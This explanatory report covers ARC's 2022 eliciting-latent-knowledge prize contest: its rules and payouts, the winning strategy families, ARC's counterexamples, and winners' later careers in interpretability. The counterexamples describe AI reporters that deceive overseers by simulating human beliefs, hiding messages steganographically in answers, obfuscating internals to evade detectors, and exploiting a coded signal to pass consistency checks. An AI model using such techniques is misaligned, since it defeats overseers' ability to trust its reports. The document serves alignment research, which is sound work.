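# What entrants in the 2022 eliciting latent knowledge contest did after the prizes were paid

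## What did the 2022 contest ask for, and what did it pay?

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training an AI model to answer questions truthfully from what it knows, including facts that people cannot check. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that does theoretical work on keeping machine learning systems in line with human interests, described the problem in a report in December 2021. In January and February 2022, ARC invited anyone to propose solutions. It had two researchers at the time, Paul Christiano and Mark Xu. ARC received 197 proposals and paid $274,000 for the best ones. Nobody solved the problem, but the rules did not require a full solution.

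### The diamond and the camera

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) introduced the problem through an imaginary building, the SmartVault, that guards a diamond. The building has so many sensors and moving parts that no person can run it, so an AI system does. The core of the system is a predictor, a model that forecasts what the camera will show next, given the footage so far and a planned sequence of actions. People judge whether the forecast footage looks good, and the system searches for actions whose forecasts they would approve.

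Some of those actions keep the diamond safe. Others let a thief take it while a fake diamond, or a screen showing the diamond still in place, fools the camera. The footage is the same either way, so people approve both. But after elaborate tampering, the camera no longer shows the room, so a predictor that still forecasts the footage correctly must represent the tampering somewhere in its internal computation. This internal information about the tampering is the latent knowledge. Christiano and colleagues thought extra cameras were worth having, but a capable enough system might fool those too, and they did not want an owner to have to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the vault's own AI.

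They proposed to ask the model instead. A reporter, a second output attached to the predictor's internal computation, would answer questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. The reporter is hard to train because nobody can supply correct answers for events that nobody understands. The obvious plan is therefore to train it on easy cases, where people are sure what happened, and hope it still answers honestly in the hard ones.

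Two quite different reporters can come out of that training. The direct translator, which is the one ARC wants, takes what the predictor has worked out about the diamond and puts it into human terms. The human simulator takes only the footage and the actions, works out what a person watching would conclude, and gives that as its answer. Here is how each would answer when someone asks whether the diamond is still there:

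| What happened | Can people label it correctly? | Human simulator | Direct translator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond safe, nothing odd on camera | Yes | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| Thief takes the diamond in plain view | Yes | "No" | "No" |
| Thief takes the diamond and fakes the footage perfectly | No | "Yes" | "No" |

Training adjusts the reporter to reduce its loss, which measures how far its answers are from the labels people gave. If people label only the cases they understand, the training data include cases like the top two rows but none like the bottom one. The two reporters give the same answers on those cases, so they have the same loss, and the loss alone doesn't favor the honest one. Mistakes in the labels favor the human simulator, because it reproduces them, while the direct translator's correct answers increase its loss.

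Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) turned this argument into a theorem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They call the bad reporter an "evaluation simulator", because the judge of its answers need not be a person. If the judge is right about everything in training but would be wrong in some situation outside it, then a training method that does not favour any of the agents that perform equally well in training may produce the evaluation simulator, however much correct feedback it uses. The proof assumes that the AI and its developers divide the world into the same set of variables, which is easier than the cases ARC had in mind. The theorem does not rule out methods that favour one agent over another because of their internal workings. In 2022 ARC had told entrants that better data probably would not be enough, and that the loss probably had to depend on the model's structure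 as well as its behaviour.

### One counterexample is enough

ARC held proposals to a worst-case standard, under which a single plausible counterexample defeats a strategy. Christiano and colleagues described their working method as a game in which a "builder" proposes a training strategy and a "breaker" describes a possible world where that strategy would produce the human simulator or some other dishonest reporter. The breaker's description includes how the predictor and people reason in that world. The builder may reply that the world is inconsistent, or that training would find the honest reporter. If the reply fails, the builder needs a new strategy.

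In one example from the report, the builder has one person operate the vault and try to fool a colleague, then takes the training labels from the operator, who knows what really happened. The operator might exploit one software flaw out of a hundred while the observer checks for three others. A reporter that imitates the observer then gets answers wrong in training, as the builder intended. The breaker responds with a reporter that imitates a more thorough person, one who checks for all hundred flaws. This reporter scores perfectly in training but still misses an attack that relies on physics no human knows.

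So the builder brings in AI assistants to teach people the missing physics. The breaker replies that ordinary training may pick up knowledge with far less computation than any process that has to explain itself to people. ARC wanted a method that needs only a little more computation than training the untrustworthy system. With the same amount of computation as the overseers' method, the predictor could still know things its overseers had not learned.

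The breaker also had to describe a case in which the reporter's answer was unambiguously wrong even though the model understood the question and knew better. The case did not have to be likely. *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals*, the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) reply to suggestions made before the contest, requires the builder to prove that a worry is impossible. One suggestion was to install sensors that the predictor is never asked to forecast and show their readings to the people who write the labels. ARC objected that the human simulator could learn to forecast the hidden sensors too, with little extra difficulty, and then answer as a person who had seen all of them would. ARC also imagined an army of tiny machines that replaces everything in the room with replicas good enough to pass almost any test, including an egg that would appear to crack and spill its yolk if someone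 broke it.

Christiano and colleagues chose such a strict rule because they feared that a method that works on human-level AI could fail soon afterwards, leaving too little time to invent another. They also found it quicker to reject ideas using simple imaginary cases than to wait for experiments. But the rule excludes strategies that might work well on the models people actually build. ARC acknowledged this and claimed only that its failure cases were possible, so losing the game is weak evidence against a strategy as practical research.

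### The rules

In *Prizes for ELK proposals*, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) asked for a training strategy that handled every counterexample it had described so far, so that the breaker, the player who proposes counterexamples, "would need to specify something new" to defeat it. An entry could win even if a counterexample ARC had not yet described would defeat it.

That was hard because the announcement listed nine features of a bad case, and a proposal had to cope with all of them together. Most of them concern a mismatch between the predictor's model of the world and a human's. ARC represented both as Bayes nets, which are diagrams of which facts depend on which. The human's model might be much simpler. Translating between the two might be arbitrarily complicated and take arbitrarily much computation, while guessing what a person would believe stayed easy. A penalty on large or slow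 reporters would then push training towards the human simulator. Other features concern the tampering itself. It might leave no trace that any later action could reveal, and the steps leading to it might have nothing recognisable in common with those of clumsier, visible tampering.

ARC offered $5,000 for any proposal that met its minimum standard. It offered $50,000 for a proposal it had not already considered that either looked promising enough or took a new idea to break. It would pay amounts in between for promising ideas it already knew, and for entries that supplied new counterexamples or otherwise clarified the problem. People could submit several proposals, but ARC would pay them only what their best one would have earned alone, and perhaps a little more. The minimum standard could also rise during the contest, because later entries had to deal with any counterexample ARC had already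 posted in the comments.

ARC kept the final say and admitted that its rules were not fully precise. It offered to look at rough outlines by email and asked for questions "no matter how 'dumb' they are". In the comments on the forum copy of *Prizes for ELK proposals*, one reader proposed guarding the diamond with a plexiglass box full of battery-powered sensors, and others asked about pseudocode in the report's appendices. ARC originally planned to judge entries until about the end of January and to stop early if enough arrived, and one reader replied that this made them hesitate to put in the time. ARC later moved the deadline to 15 February.

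### The money

ARC opened the contest by rewarding four people who had already made proposals. It then judged the proposals that arrived before 14 January as a first round, and paid $70,000 for 30 proposals from 25 people. Alignment Research Center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* lists the recipients and the amounts, which makes these early awards the best documented part of the contest.

| Recipient | Award | Stage |
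|---|---|---|
| David Dalrymple | $5,000 | Retroactive |
| Ramana Kumar | $3,000 | Retroactive |
| John Maxwell | $2,000 | Retroactive |
| Yonadav Shavit | $1,000 | Retroactive |
| Sam Marks | $20,000 | First round |
| Dmitrii Krasheninnikov | $10,000 | First round |
| Jacob Hilton | $10,000 | First round |
| Scott Viteri | $10,000 | First round |
| "P", who asked to stay anonymous | $10,000 | First round |
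| Jacob Hilton and Holly Mandel | $5,000 | First round |
| Maria Shakhova | $5,000 | First round |

(The announcement gives the number of winners as eight but lists seven, counting P.) Holden Karnofsky's proposals would have earned $15,000, but he could not take the prize because he sat on ARC's board. Dalrymple wrote in a comment under *ELK First Round Contest Winners* that he would have been about half as likely to find his idea without an earlier comment by Viteri, so he had suggested giving Viteri a quarter of his prize. He believed ARC had done so.

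Most entries came later, and Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* put the final count at 197 proposals, which earned 32 prizes of between $5,000 and $20,000 and 24 honorable mentions of $1,000 each. The honorable mentions account for $24,000 of the $274,000 total, which leaves $250,000 for the 32 prizes, a mean of about $7,800. The $11,000 in retroactive awards seems to have been paid in addition to the $274,000, since sums of $2,000 and $3,000 fit neither category.

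The typical prize was near the bottom of the advertised range, and ARC never gave the $50,000 award. According to ARC's summary of the entries, several contained tricks or counterexamples that were new to it, but most explored approaches it had already considered. ARC said it had underestimated how similar different people's proposals would be. This overlap may explain the smaller awards, and under the rules an idea ARC already knew could not earn the top sum, however good it was.

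The prizes are a rough guide to quality. ARC acknowledged making "many fuzzy judgment calls" and applying slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest, and it warned that the lack of a prize was not a consistent signal of a proposal's value. If each of the seven first-round awards counts as one of the 32 prizes, those seven averaged $10,000 and the other 25 averaged $7,200. The gap could reflect the different standards or differences between the entries.

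### What ARC wanted from it

ARC's most obvious aim was to find a better strategy, one "for which we can't think of any counterexample", and it believed it had explored only a small fraction of the possible strategies. The natural way to judge whether the contest met that aim is to check whether anyone, at ARC or elsewhere, went on developing a strategy that an entrant had submitted. Christiano and colleagues also hoped that by the end of 2022 they would be much closer to either solving the problem or understanding what made it so difficult.

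ARC put at least as much weight on teaching. It said a major purpose of the contest was to "provide support for people understanding the problem well enough to start contributing", and that it was not trying to reward only ideas that were new to it. *ARC's first technical report*, the post that announced the ELK report, gave the same aim of explaining the research to people "in enough detail that they could start to do it themselves". An entrant could serve this aim even if their strategy broke within an hour or they won nothing. One commenter on the first-round results described spending a lot of time in what seemed to be blind alleys, but had picked up some basics of modern machine learning. A recipient of a retroactive prize, who had been using the forum LessWrong for about a month, said the award made them want to try harder at ELK. This report treats staying on ELK as a different result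 from taking the training into another part of AI safety.

When Karnofsky urged people to enter, he said the contest was mainly meant to find potential hires for the Alignment Research Center (ARC). He also thought it was worthwhile for people who would never work there, because more of them would come to understand this kind of research by doing it, and he passed on ARC's worry that good candidates were ruling themselves out for lack of experience. ARC's *ARC is hiring!* describes an opening for one or two researchers in early 2022. The contest could therefore have fully met its recruitment aim even if nearly all the prizewinners went to work elsewhere.

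## Which strategies won, and what broke each of them?

The winning proposals fell into six families, and ARC described a counterexample to each family. In *ELK prize results*, the Alignment Research Center named the winners:

| Strategy | Winners ARC lists |
|---|---|
| Make the reporter useful to another AI | Hoagy Cunningham; Gary Dunkerley; Gabor Fuisz; Curtis Huebner; Holden Karnofsky; Victoria Krakovna with Vikrant Varma and Ramana Kumar; Dmitrii Krasheninnikov; James Lucassen; John Maxwell; Edmund Mills; James Payor; Mary Phuong; Andreas Robinson; Stefan Schouten; Carl Shulman; Simon Skade |
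| Require the reporter to be continuous | Sam Marks |
| Penalize dependence on too many parts of the predictor | Bryan Chen; Jacob Hilton; Holden Karnofsky; Thane Ruthenis; Maria Shakhova; Kevin Wang |
| Compress the predictor's state | Adam Jermyn with Nicholas Schiefer; "P" |
| Use the reporter to define causal interventions | Abram Demski |
| Train a sequence of reporters | Beth Barnes with Nate Thomas; Oam Patel; Derek Shiller |

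Counting each team once, the table has 29 entries, 16 of them in the top row. This is consistent with ARC's remark that most entries explored approaches it had already considered. The list is incomplete, though, because Scott Viteri and Holly Mandel won money in the first round but aren't listed under any family. ARC also told one entrant that it had been inconsistent about listing people more than once.

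ARC gave only an honorable mention to good proposals that failed to a counterexample it had already listed, or to one that required no real new assumption about the world. So the counterexamples to the prizewinners are mostly more far-fetched.

Some popular ideas fell outside these families. Many entrants wanted AI assistants to help people write better labels, but ARC's human simulator already imitates a person with that kind of help. Others proposed training the reporter in simulated worlds, where the right answers are known. ARC doubted that anyone could build enough realistic simulations, and a reporter that is honest in a simulation might not be honest outside it. Another idea was to train many reporters and keep those that agree. But if training favors a particular kind of human simulator, reporters of that kind will agree with each other too.

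### Answers that another AI can use

When the footage shows nothing odd, the direct translator's answers still depend on whether the diamond is safe, and the human simulator's don't. Some entrants therefore proposed to reward reporters whose answers vary more, for instance when the predictor's activations change. (Activations are the numbers a neural network computes internally while it processes an input.)

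A dishonest reporter can earn this reward by using the activations to pick, at random, a world that a person watching the footage would consider possible, and then describing that world. Its answers vary a great deal but have nothing to do with the diamond. ARC had already listed this counterexample, so the best of these proposals earned only honorable mentions.

The most popular prizewinning family tries to reward only useful variation. In its most common version, training has three steps:

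1. The reporter answers questions about what happened in the vault.
2. A second AI reads the answers and tries to guess the predictor's activations from them.
3. The reporter gets a reward if the guess is good.

A human simulator should do badly here because its answers leave out whatever the camera missed. Random answers should also do badly if the second AI has limited computing power, since it would struggle to work out which activations produced them. Other entrants had the second AI forecast future footage, attack the sensors, or defend them. Krakovna, Varma and Kumar made the predictor depend on the reporter's output, so anything the reporter left out would make the forecasts worse.

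The reporter can defeat this strategy by hiding messages in its answers, which is called steganography. If it has four ways of wording "yes", each choice carries two bits, so thirty answers can carry sixty bits about the activations without telling a human reader anything new. When people don't know the answer to a question, the reporter can also say "yes" or "no" according to a private code. The second AI learns the code, and the reward goes up. ARC thought such channels would essentially always exist, so a proposal that they defeated earned only an honorable mention.

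The prizewinners tried to stop the reporter from hiding messages in its answers. They limited it to a small set of possible answers or removed differences in wording, and they required all its answers to be consistent with each other so that it could not make up each one separately. ARC replied that the reporter could still send a message by choosing an entire imaginary world that matches the footage, contains no contradictions, and has details that spell out the message. For example, almost nothing in the vault constrains what the reporter can say about events on the dark side of the moon.

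A builder can avoid asking about the moon, but that doesn't help much when tampering is possible, because the footage then leaves many relevant details open, including whether any tampering took place. The reporter would answer that question in whichever way carried the most information. ARC was not sure that a reporter could do all this with a practical amount of computation. It called assuming so a "substantive additional pessimistic assumption", and paid prizes to the proposals that forced it to make one.

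One entrant argued that ARC had put a proposal of theirs in the wrong place, because it did not reward informative answers at all. The idea was to train a model that works in the opposite direction from a reporter: it takes a question Q and an answer A, and generates the activations that would go with them. To answer a new question, one takes the predictor's actual activations, z, and picks the answer that maximizes

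P(A | Q) × P(z | Q, A).

The first factor is how likely the answer is before seeing the activations, and the second is how likely the activations are if the answer is right. By Bayes' rule, their product is largest for the most probable answer given the activations. Hiding a code in the answers would not help, since the model does best by matching the true distribution of activations. The entrant also expected the honest version to be simpler, because it links the word "diamond" directly to the predictor's representation of a diamond, while a dishonest version has to work out every scene that a person would wrongly think contains a diamond.

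ARC admitted that it had misremembered the proposal, and agreed that it looked more promising than the versions that steganography defeats. Its tentative counterexample was that the model might generate the signs of tampering before it generates the fate of the diamond. Those signs would imply that the person who gave the answer had probably been fooled, so the model would stop treating "yes" as evidence that the diamond was there. ARC said it had not yet described this formally and would think about it more. The case against this entry was therefore weaker than the label on its family implies.

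### The rising screen

Sam Marks, who won the largest award of the first round, proposed requiring the reporter to be continuous. ARC explained the idea with a robber who puts a screen in front of the camera, showing a film of the room with the diamond in it. A viewer would see the screen moving into place if the robber put it up slowly, but would notice nothing if it went up entirely between two frames.

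Now imagine a series of robberies in which the screen takes 1 second to go up, then 0.5 seconds, then 0.25, and so on. ARC supposed that the tenth attempt is the first one fast enough to escape the camera. Someone asks each reporter whether the diamond is in the room:

| Attempt | Time the screen takes | Visible on camera? | Human simulator | Direct translator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 second | Yes | "No" | "No" |
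| 2 | 0.5 seconds | Yes | "No" | "No" |
| 3 | 0.25 seconds | Yes | "No" | "No" |
| 9 | About 0.004 seconds | Yes | "No" | "No" |
| 10 | About 0.002 seconds | No | "Yes" | "No" |

The robbery barely changes between the ninth and tenth attempts, but the human simulator's answer flips. The simulator infers from the footage what happened in the room, and a tiny difference in the room can change what a viewer believes happened. Even if the footage is a continuous function of what happens in the world, the inverse of that function can have jumps.

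Marks's strategy penalizes these jumps. Training searches for pairs of cases in which the predictor's activations are very close, and compares the reporter's answers. This is easiest for questions with numerical answers, such as where an object is. If z and z′ are two nearby sets of activations, and r(z) is the position the reporter gives for the diamond, the penalty is large when r(z) and r(z′) are far apart. The human simulator would be penalized between attempts nine and ten, where the diamond's reported position jumps from the robber's bag to the pedestal.

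This strategy depends on similar activations representing similar worlds. ARC's counterexample is a predictor that stores its information as sentences. "The diamond is on the pedestal" and "the diamond is not on the pedestal" differ by one short word, so their stored forms may be very close. The direct translator has to give opposite answers for them, so it incurs the penalty. A human simulator, whose answers depend only on the footage, may incur a smaller one, in which case the penalty would push training towards the wrong reporter.

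One repair might be to make the predictor learn a smoother representation, for example one in which the footage changes gradually as the activations change. ARC wasn't sure that such a representation always exists. Even if it does, small changes in the world can have large effects. A slight change in a ball's momentum, for example, can put it somewhere quite different a few seconds later, and the direct translator would have to report that jump too. ARC had not found a definition of continuity that reliably favors the direct translator, but it did not show that none exists. Whether real networks store facts in such an awkward way is a separate question that people can study by experiment.

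### Limiting what the reporter can see

The next two families try to withhold the information the human simulator needs, which is the footage or at least enough to predict what a viewer will believe. The direct translator can use earlier steps in the predictor's computation, where it computes what happened to the diamond. Christiano and colleagues had already considered penalizing a reporter for using late steps, and several entrants looked for better ways to exploit the same difference.

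Some wanted to charge the reporter for each activation it reads. Others added a "reconstructor", a model that sees the same activations as the reporter and tries to recreate the footage, and penalized the reporter when the reconstructor succeeded. ARC's answer depended on who chooses the activations:

- If the reporter chooses afresh for every question, it may sometimes need fewer activations to guess a person's belief than to find the truth. Suppose a robber disables the camera in the morning and comes back for the diamond at night. The predictor can tell what viewers will believe by lunchtime, before it has worked out whether the robbery succeeds.
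- If the designer fixes a small set of activations for each question, the direct translator may not find what it needs there. A predictor that keeps a running list of facts might store the diamond's location in a different place each time, depending on what else it noticed first.
- If training gives each reporter a random selection, the hope is that some selections allow honest answers but not human simulation. But if human simulation needs far fewer activations, almost any selection that is good enough for the direct translator will also be good enough for the simulator.

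ARC found it hard to decide whether these failures were new, because the failure of a reporter that chooses its own activations has the same structure as one in the original ELK report. Most of the proposals avoided this difficulty by including other ingredients that required a more complicated counterexample.

Jermyn and Schiefer, and separately P, proposed compressing the predictor's state before passing it to the reporter. The compressed summary, Z, must contain enough information to answer a large set of questions but not enough to recreate the footage. An honest reporter should still be able to answer from Z, while a human simulator should no longer have the details required to imitate a viewer.

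However, the compressor itself might simulate the human viewer. It could estimate how likely the viewer would consider each possible set of answers, then use those probabilities to encode the answers as briefly as possible. The code would reproduce all the viewer's mistakes. It would also be shorter than an honest summary, because it would leave out everything in the predictor's state that means nothing to people.

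ARC was less sure of this counterexample than of most others. The simplest way to build such a code is to go through every possible world, which is not feasible, so the bad compressor needs an approximation that takes far less computation. ARC thought one might exist in some settings, but conceded that the strategy "really does seem to make a bad reporter's job harder". It expected a real compressor to translate honestly in some places and imitate people in others. Of the six families, this is one of the more likely to help in practice despite failing in the worst case.

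### Changing the predictor

Abram Demski's proposal tests whether the reporter's answers stay consistent when the predictor's state is changed. A person first questions the reporter about an ordinary case, then picks a question and a different answer to it, such as that the diamond is not on the pedestal. The system makes the smallest change to the predictor's state that gets the reporter to give the new answer. It then reruns the parts of the predictor's computation that come after the change, and the reporter answers more questions about the result. The person judges whether the new answers are consistent with each other. For instance, if the diamond is gone, a scale under the pedestal should show a lower weight.

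The test works best if each answer depends on a small, fixed part of the predictor, because the system then has a definite part to change. ARC had already argued that answers might not depend on such a part. If they don't, the reporter can defeat the test by monitoring one piece of the computation, which ARC calls the signal. While the signal looks normal, the reporter answers as a human viewer would. When the signal looks altered, the reporter treats the alteration as a coded message such as "pretend the diamond is missing" and answers as a person who believed that would. Altering the signal requires a smaller change than altering the predictor's whole picture of the room, so the search for the smallest change finds the signal first. The follow-up answers are all consistent, but they reveal nothing about the diamond.

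Shiller, Barnes and Thomas, and Patel proposed starting with a weak predictor and working up through a series, M₁ to M_N, each slightly more capable than the last, with matching reporters R₁ to R_N. With a very simple predictor, honest translation may be the easiest way to answer questions, so R₁ should be a direct translator. From then on, training rewards each reporter for being a small modification of the one before it. Switching from honest translation to human simulation always adds some fixed amount of complexity, so if the steps are small enough, updating the honest reporter should always add less. ARC noted that many machine learning researchers similarly expect a system that is honest early in training to stay honest, because staying honest takes only small updates.

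ARC's counterexample uses Conway's Game of Life, a grid of squares that switch on and off according to a simple rule. A predictor can calculate every square, or it can track "gliders", small patterns that travel across the grid. There may be no halfway point between these methods, but the predictor can still change smoothly by giving the glider method a tiny weight in its forecast and slowly increasing it. The direct translator, however, needs a new part for reading gliders as soon as that weight is above zero. If human simulation is simpler than that part, training will add a human simulator for gliders and keep the honest direct translator for squares. Whether the reporter is honest about a fact then depends on how the predictor stores it.

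The predictor might have its own way of converting gliders into squares, which the reporter could borrow. ARC answered by assuming that the predictor gains more from improving the glider method than from learning the conversion, so this defense works only if that assumption is wrong.

ARC's discussion of the prizes includes a seventh strategy, with no names listed. The predictor would hand part of its work to another AI that reasons in human terms, on the assumption that it would get useful help only if it described the situation honestly. ARC objected that the predictor could get better help by lying. For example, it might describe a room where a computer is running a calculation the predictor wants done, and say that everything depends on the output. The other AI would then do the calculation.

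### Is one imagined failure enough?

Several of these counterexamples involve mechanisms that nobody has seen a network learn. Entrants argued with ARC about this most sharply over the other family of proposals that earned only honorable mentions. These proposals try to detect a human simulator from its internals. To imitate a person, the simulator must contain a model of how that person thinks, so a second AI with access to the reporter's activations should be able to predict human behavior easily. Training would penalize any reporter whose activations make this prediction easier.

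ARC replied that a reporter could scramble its own workings. It pointed to indistinguishability obfuscation, a cryptographic technique for rewriting a program so that it produces the same outputs but its code reveals as little as possible about how it works. A human simulator scrambled this way would give the same answers without helping the second AI.

One entrant thought scrambling would take an absurd amount of computation. They cited a 2017 experiment in which scrambling a function that only checks whether 32 inputs are all true took 23.5 minutes and produced 11.6 gigabytes. Another method would take an estimated 10²⁷ years to scramble a circuit that multiplies two-bit numbers. ARC answered that scrambling multiplies a program's size by a constant factor, however large, while ARC's counterexamples allow the direct translator to be any number of times more complex than the human simulator.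 In the worst case, the scrambled simulator is therefore still less complex than the translator. A dishonest reporter also wouldn't need cryptographically strong scrambling, since much weaker scrambling would defeat these proposals.

The entrant accepted that this was enough to win ARC's game, but still expected the side trying to read the network to win in practice. Training shapes a network's activations so that later parts of the same network can use them, and another network should be able to learn to use them too. ARC agreed that a network could probably learn to read a scrambled reporter through ordinary training, but objected that the proposals require unscrambling the reporter to be easier than learning to simulate a human from scratch. Neither side had evidence from real reporters, and the overhead figures are for cryptographic software, not for anything a network learned.

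Another entrant, who had moved to Berkeley shortly before taking part, objected to the worst-case standard as a whole. They found it more natural to rank proposals by how much each one reduces the chance of disaster, and wanted ARC to say what research on medium-difficulty cases would look like. They also asked what would change ARC's mind, and whether it would keep looking for a worst-case solution if very capable AI were two years away and none had been found.

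Paul Christiano had answered part of this before the contest, in *My research methodology*. He argued that a method designed for the worst case has a good chance of working on future AI systems even if nobody knows what they will look like. He responded to the complaint that his failure stories involve unrealistically simple minds by saying he had not seen any alignment method that works because a model is complicated. He therefore doubted that a method would succeed on messy reasoning if it failed on simple reasoning.

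Christiano also tried to break his own stories. In one, an AI predicts everything by simulating atoms, including those of the computer it runs on. He dropped this story after realizing that no computer can simulate itself in that much detail. He then found the same difficulty in a more realistic version, where the AI reasons at a higher level but in concepts unfamiliar to people.

Christiano wanted theory and experiments to proceed in parallel. He put the chance of finding a strategy with no plausible failure story at 25–50%, and thought it about as likely as not that no big theoretical insight was coming and only experiments would matter. On that view, a strategy may still deserve an experiment even if someone has found a plausible way for it to fail.

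After ARC published the results, a reader argued that ARC ruled out the most promising solutions by refusing to relax the problem. The reader reasoned that many models fit the same training data, so any method has to assume something about the trained model's structure, and no such assumption holds for every possible model. ARC's researchers had said they would probably not relax the problem until they found a counterexample that seemed to show why the full problem was impossible to solve. They put the chance of solving it in full at perhaps one in three.

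## Where did the winners and other entrants go next?

The Alignment Research Center awarded 32 prizes, and its *ELK prize results* contains 32 names, but the names and prizes don't match one to one. One of the people named, Holden Karnofsky, couldn't take the money. Seven other people entered in three teams. Scott Viteri and Holly Mandel appear only in the center's earlier list of first-round winners, where Jacob Hilton appears twice.

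Adding Viteri and Mandel gives 34 people. If every other winner or team received exactly one prize, these people account for 29 of the 32 prizes. The other three may have gone to people left out of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) summary, which covered only about 90% of the submissions, or to winners already counted who received a second prize. ARC's rules did not allow a separate prize for each proposal, but it seems to have made exceptions, since Hilton received two.

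### A count of the winners

Here are the 34 people, sorted by what they did after the contest:

| After the contest | People | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Kept developing their own strategy for more than a year | Nobody confirmed | 0 |
| Studied latent knowledge by other methods | Dmitrii Krasheninnikov, Sam Marks, Oam Patel, Stefan Schouten, Vikrant Varma | 5 |
| Did other AI safety work | Hoagy Cunningham, Jacob Hilton, Adam Jermyn, Nicholas Schiefer | 4 |
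| Already had an established career | Beth Barnes, Abram Demski, Holden Karnofsky, Victoria Krakovna, Ramana Kumar, Carl Shulman, Nate Thomas | 7 |
| Later work not traced | Bryan Chen, Gary Dunkerley, Gabor Fuisz, Curtis Huebner, James Lucassen, Holly Mandel, John Maxwell, Edmund Mills, James Payor, Mary Phuong, Andreas Robinson, Thane Ruthenis, Maria Shakhova, Derek Shiller, Simon Skade, Scott Viteri, Kevin Wang | 17 |
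| Anonymous | "P" | 1 |

The counts are minimums, because many of the 17 people whose later work the census doesn't trace may still be in AI safety. The table has no row for people who left the field, because a gap in the record doesn't prove that someone left.

Of the people with traced careers, nine had careers that their earlier standing doesn't explain, and all nine stayed in AI safety. Their careers can't be used to estimate a retention rate, because someone who publishes on AI safety is much easier to trace than someone who took up other work. Marks, for instance, worked with Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues on getting language models to reveal facts that the researchers had trained them to deny knowing. Hilton later joined ARC itself, so whether he stopped working on eliciting latent knowledge depends on how one classifies ARC's later research.

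The prize can't explain the careers of the seven established people. Thomas was already running Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory that later became known for work on controlling untrusted models. Demski was a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Shulman was at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and Krakovna and Kumar worked at DeepMind, as did their teammate Varma. Barnes, who later founded the evaluation group METR, had already studied debate between AI systems as a way to get truthful answers. Karnofsky was co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research. He estimated that he spent 20 to 30 hours on the contest, and said that by the end he understood the ELK report well enough to nitpick it but had no solution that excited him.

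People who already work on AI safety also find it easier to enter such contests. After an earlier series of prizes for AI alignment research, a commenter said that, as far as they could see, none of the 16 awards had gone to someone with a full-time project in another area. One winner replied that they had developed their idea in their spare time while researching computational molecule design and finishing coursework. Even so, many of the prizewinners who later work in AI safety would have done so anyway.

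### Three winners who moved to interpretability

Cunningham, Jermyn and Schiefer went into interpretability, the study of how neural networks compute their outputs.

| Winner | Before or during the contest | Main later public work | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoagy Cunningham | Wrote about AI safety on LessWrong from 2019 | Sparse autoencoders; cheap monitoring of AI systems | Working with Anthropic's research teams, 2025 |
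| Adam Jermyn | Astrophysicist at the Flatiron Institute | Risks of predictive models; interpretability | Anthropic, 2025 |
| Nicholas Schiefer | Not established | Superposition; interpretability; model honesty | Anthropic |

Cunningham's LessWrong posts, written under the name Hoagy, trace the path from the contest entry to the later research. The entry, posted on 9 March 2022, was about having a model take notes as it reasons. A follow-up on 30 April was about keeping hidden messages out of the notes, the weakness ARC had found in this family of strategies. By July, Cunningham was rebuilding EfficientZero, a system that learns to play video games. The interpretability research first appeared publicly in June 2023, more than a year after the contest, when Cunningham and Logan Riggs reproduced experiments by the AI company Conjecture.

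Those experiments concerned an obstacle to interpreting a network. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers can't tell which of them is present just from seeing that the neuron is active. A possible cause is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by assigning each feature a direction in the space of activations. For example, only two directions in a plane can be at right angles, but a network could represent three features there by spacing their directions 120° apart. The directions overlap, but this causes little confusion as long as the features are rarely active together.

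Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, tried to recover such directions. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that takes a set of activations x and rebuilds it from a list of feature strengths c:

c = ReLU(Mx + b)

x̂ = Mᵀc

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, each row of M is the direction of one feature, and b is a set of adjustable offsets. Training looks for values of M and b that minimize

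‖x − x̂‖² + α‖c‖₁

The first term is the error in the rebuilt activations. The second adds up the feature strengths, which pushes the autoencoder to represent each x with only a few features. A higher α strengthens this push but usually makes the rebuilt activations less accurate. If a layer has 512 activations at each position, a dictionary twice that size has 1,024 features.

This training needs no labels, which makes it attractive for ELK, where people would label the tampered cases wrongly. But the autoencoder produces only a list of directions. Someone still has to work out what each one means, and a feature that seems to mean "the diamond is on the pedestal" could instead track whether a viewer would believe it is there.

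To check whether the features made sense, Cunningham and colleagues used a scoring method from OpenAI. A language model reads passages where a feature is active, writes a description of the feature, and uses that description to predict how active it will be on other passages. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity. The first five features in one dictionary, not picked for clarity, scored between −0.11 and 0.57. The feature described as "Instances of the letter 'W' and words beginning with 'w'" scored 0.55, while one described as legal terms and court references scored 0.19.

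On average, the learned features scored well above individual neurons and several standard ways of splitting up activations. The advantage shrank in later layers and almost disappeared in the last one. The researchers thought the scoring method might partly explain this, since it is based on the text that activates a feature and not on the feature's effect on the output.

They tested that effect by hand in a few cases. One feature was active mostly on apostrophes, and when they removed it, the main change was that the model became less likely to write "s" next, as in "let's". They also wanted to know whether a few features could account for a whole behavior, so they gave the model unfinished sentences. In one, Alice and Bob go to a store and Alice hands a snack to someone, and the model should supply the name "Bob". The test had four steps:

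1. Run the model on a version of the sentence with "Vanessa" in place of "Bob", and save the feature strengths.
2. Run it on the original sentence.
3. Replace some of the features in this second run with the saved ones.
4. Measure how close the model's output gets to its output for the "Vanessa" sentence.

The researchers needed fewer replacements and smaller changes with the sparse features than with principal component analysis, a standard method of finding the main directions in data. A dictionary trained without the sparsity term did not have this advantage. The result shows that the features affect what the model does in at least one simple task, but not that a model's knowledge of a complicated event would appear as a few tidy features.

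The task came from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), whose first author is a Kevin Wang. Wang and colleagues studied GPT-2 small, an early language model that gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one in 99.3% of their examples. They traced most of this behavior to 26 attention heads, the parts of the network that move information between words. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", some heads detect that "John" appears twice. Others keep later heads from attending to "John", and a third set copies the remaining name, "Mary", to the output.

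Wang and colleagues found that when they disabled the heads that copy the name, backup heads copied it instead. Anyone who looks only at the network's normal operation would miss these backups. Their account also failed the hardest of their own completeness tests, even though the behavior it explained was simple.

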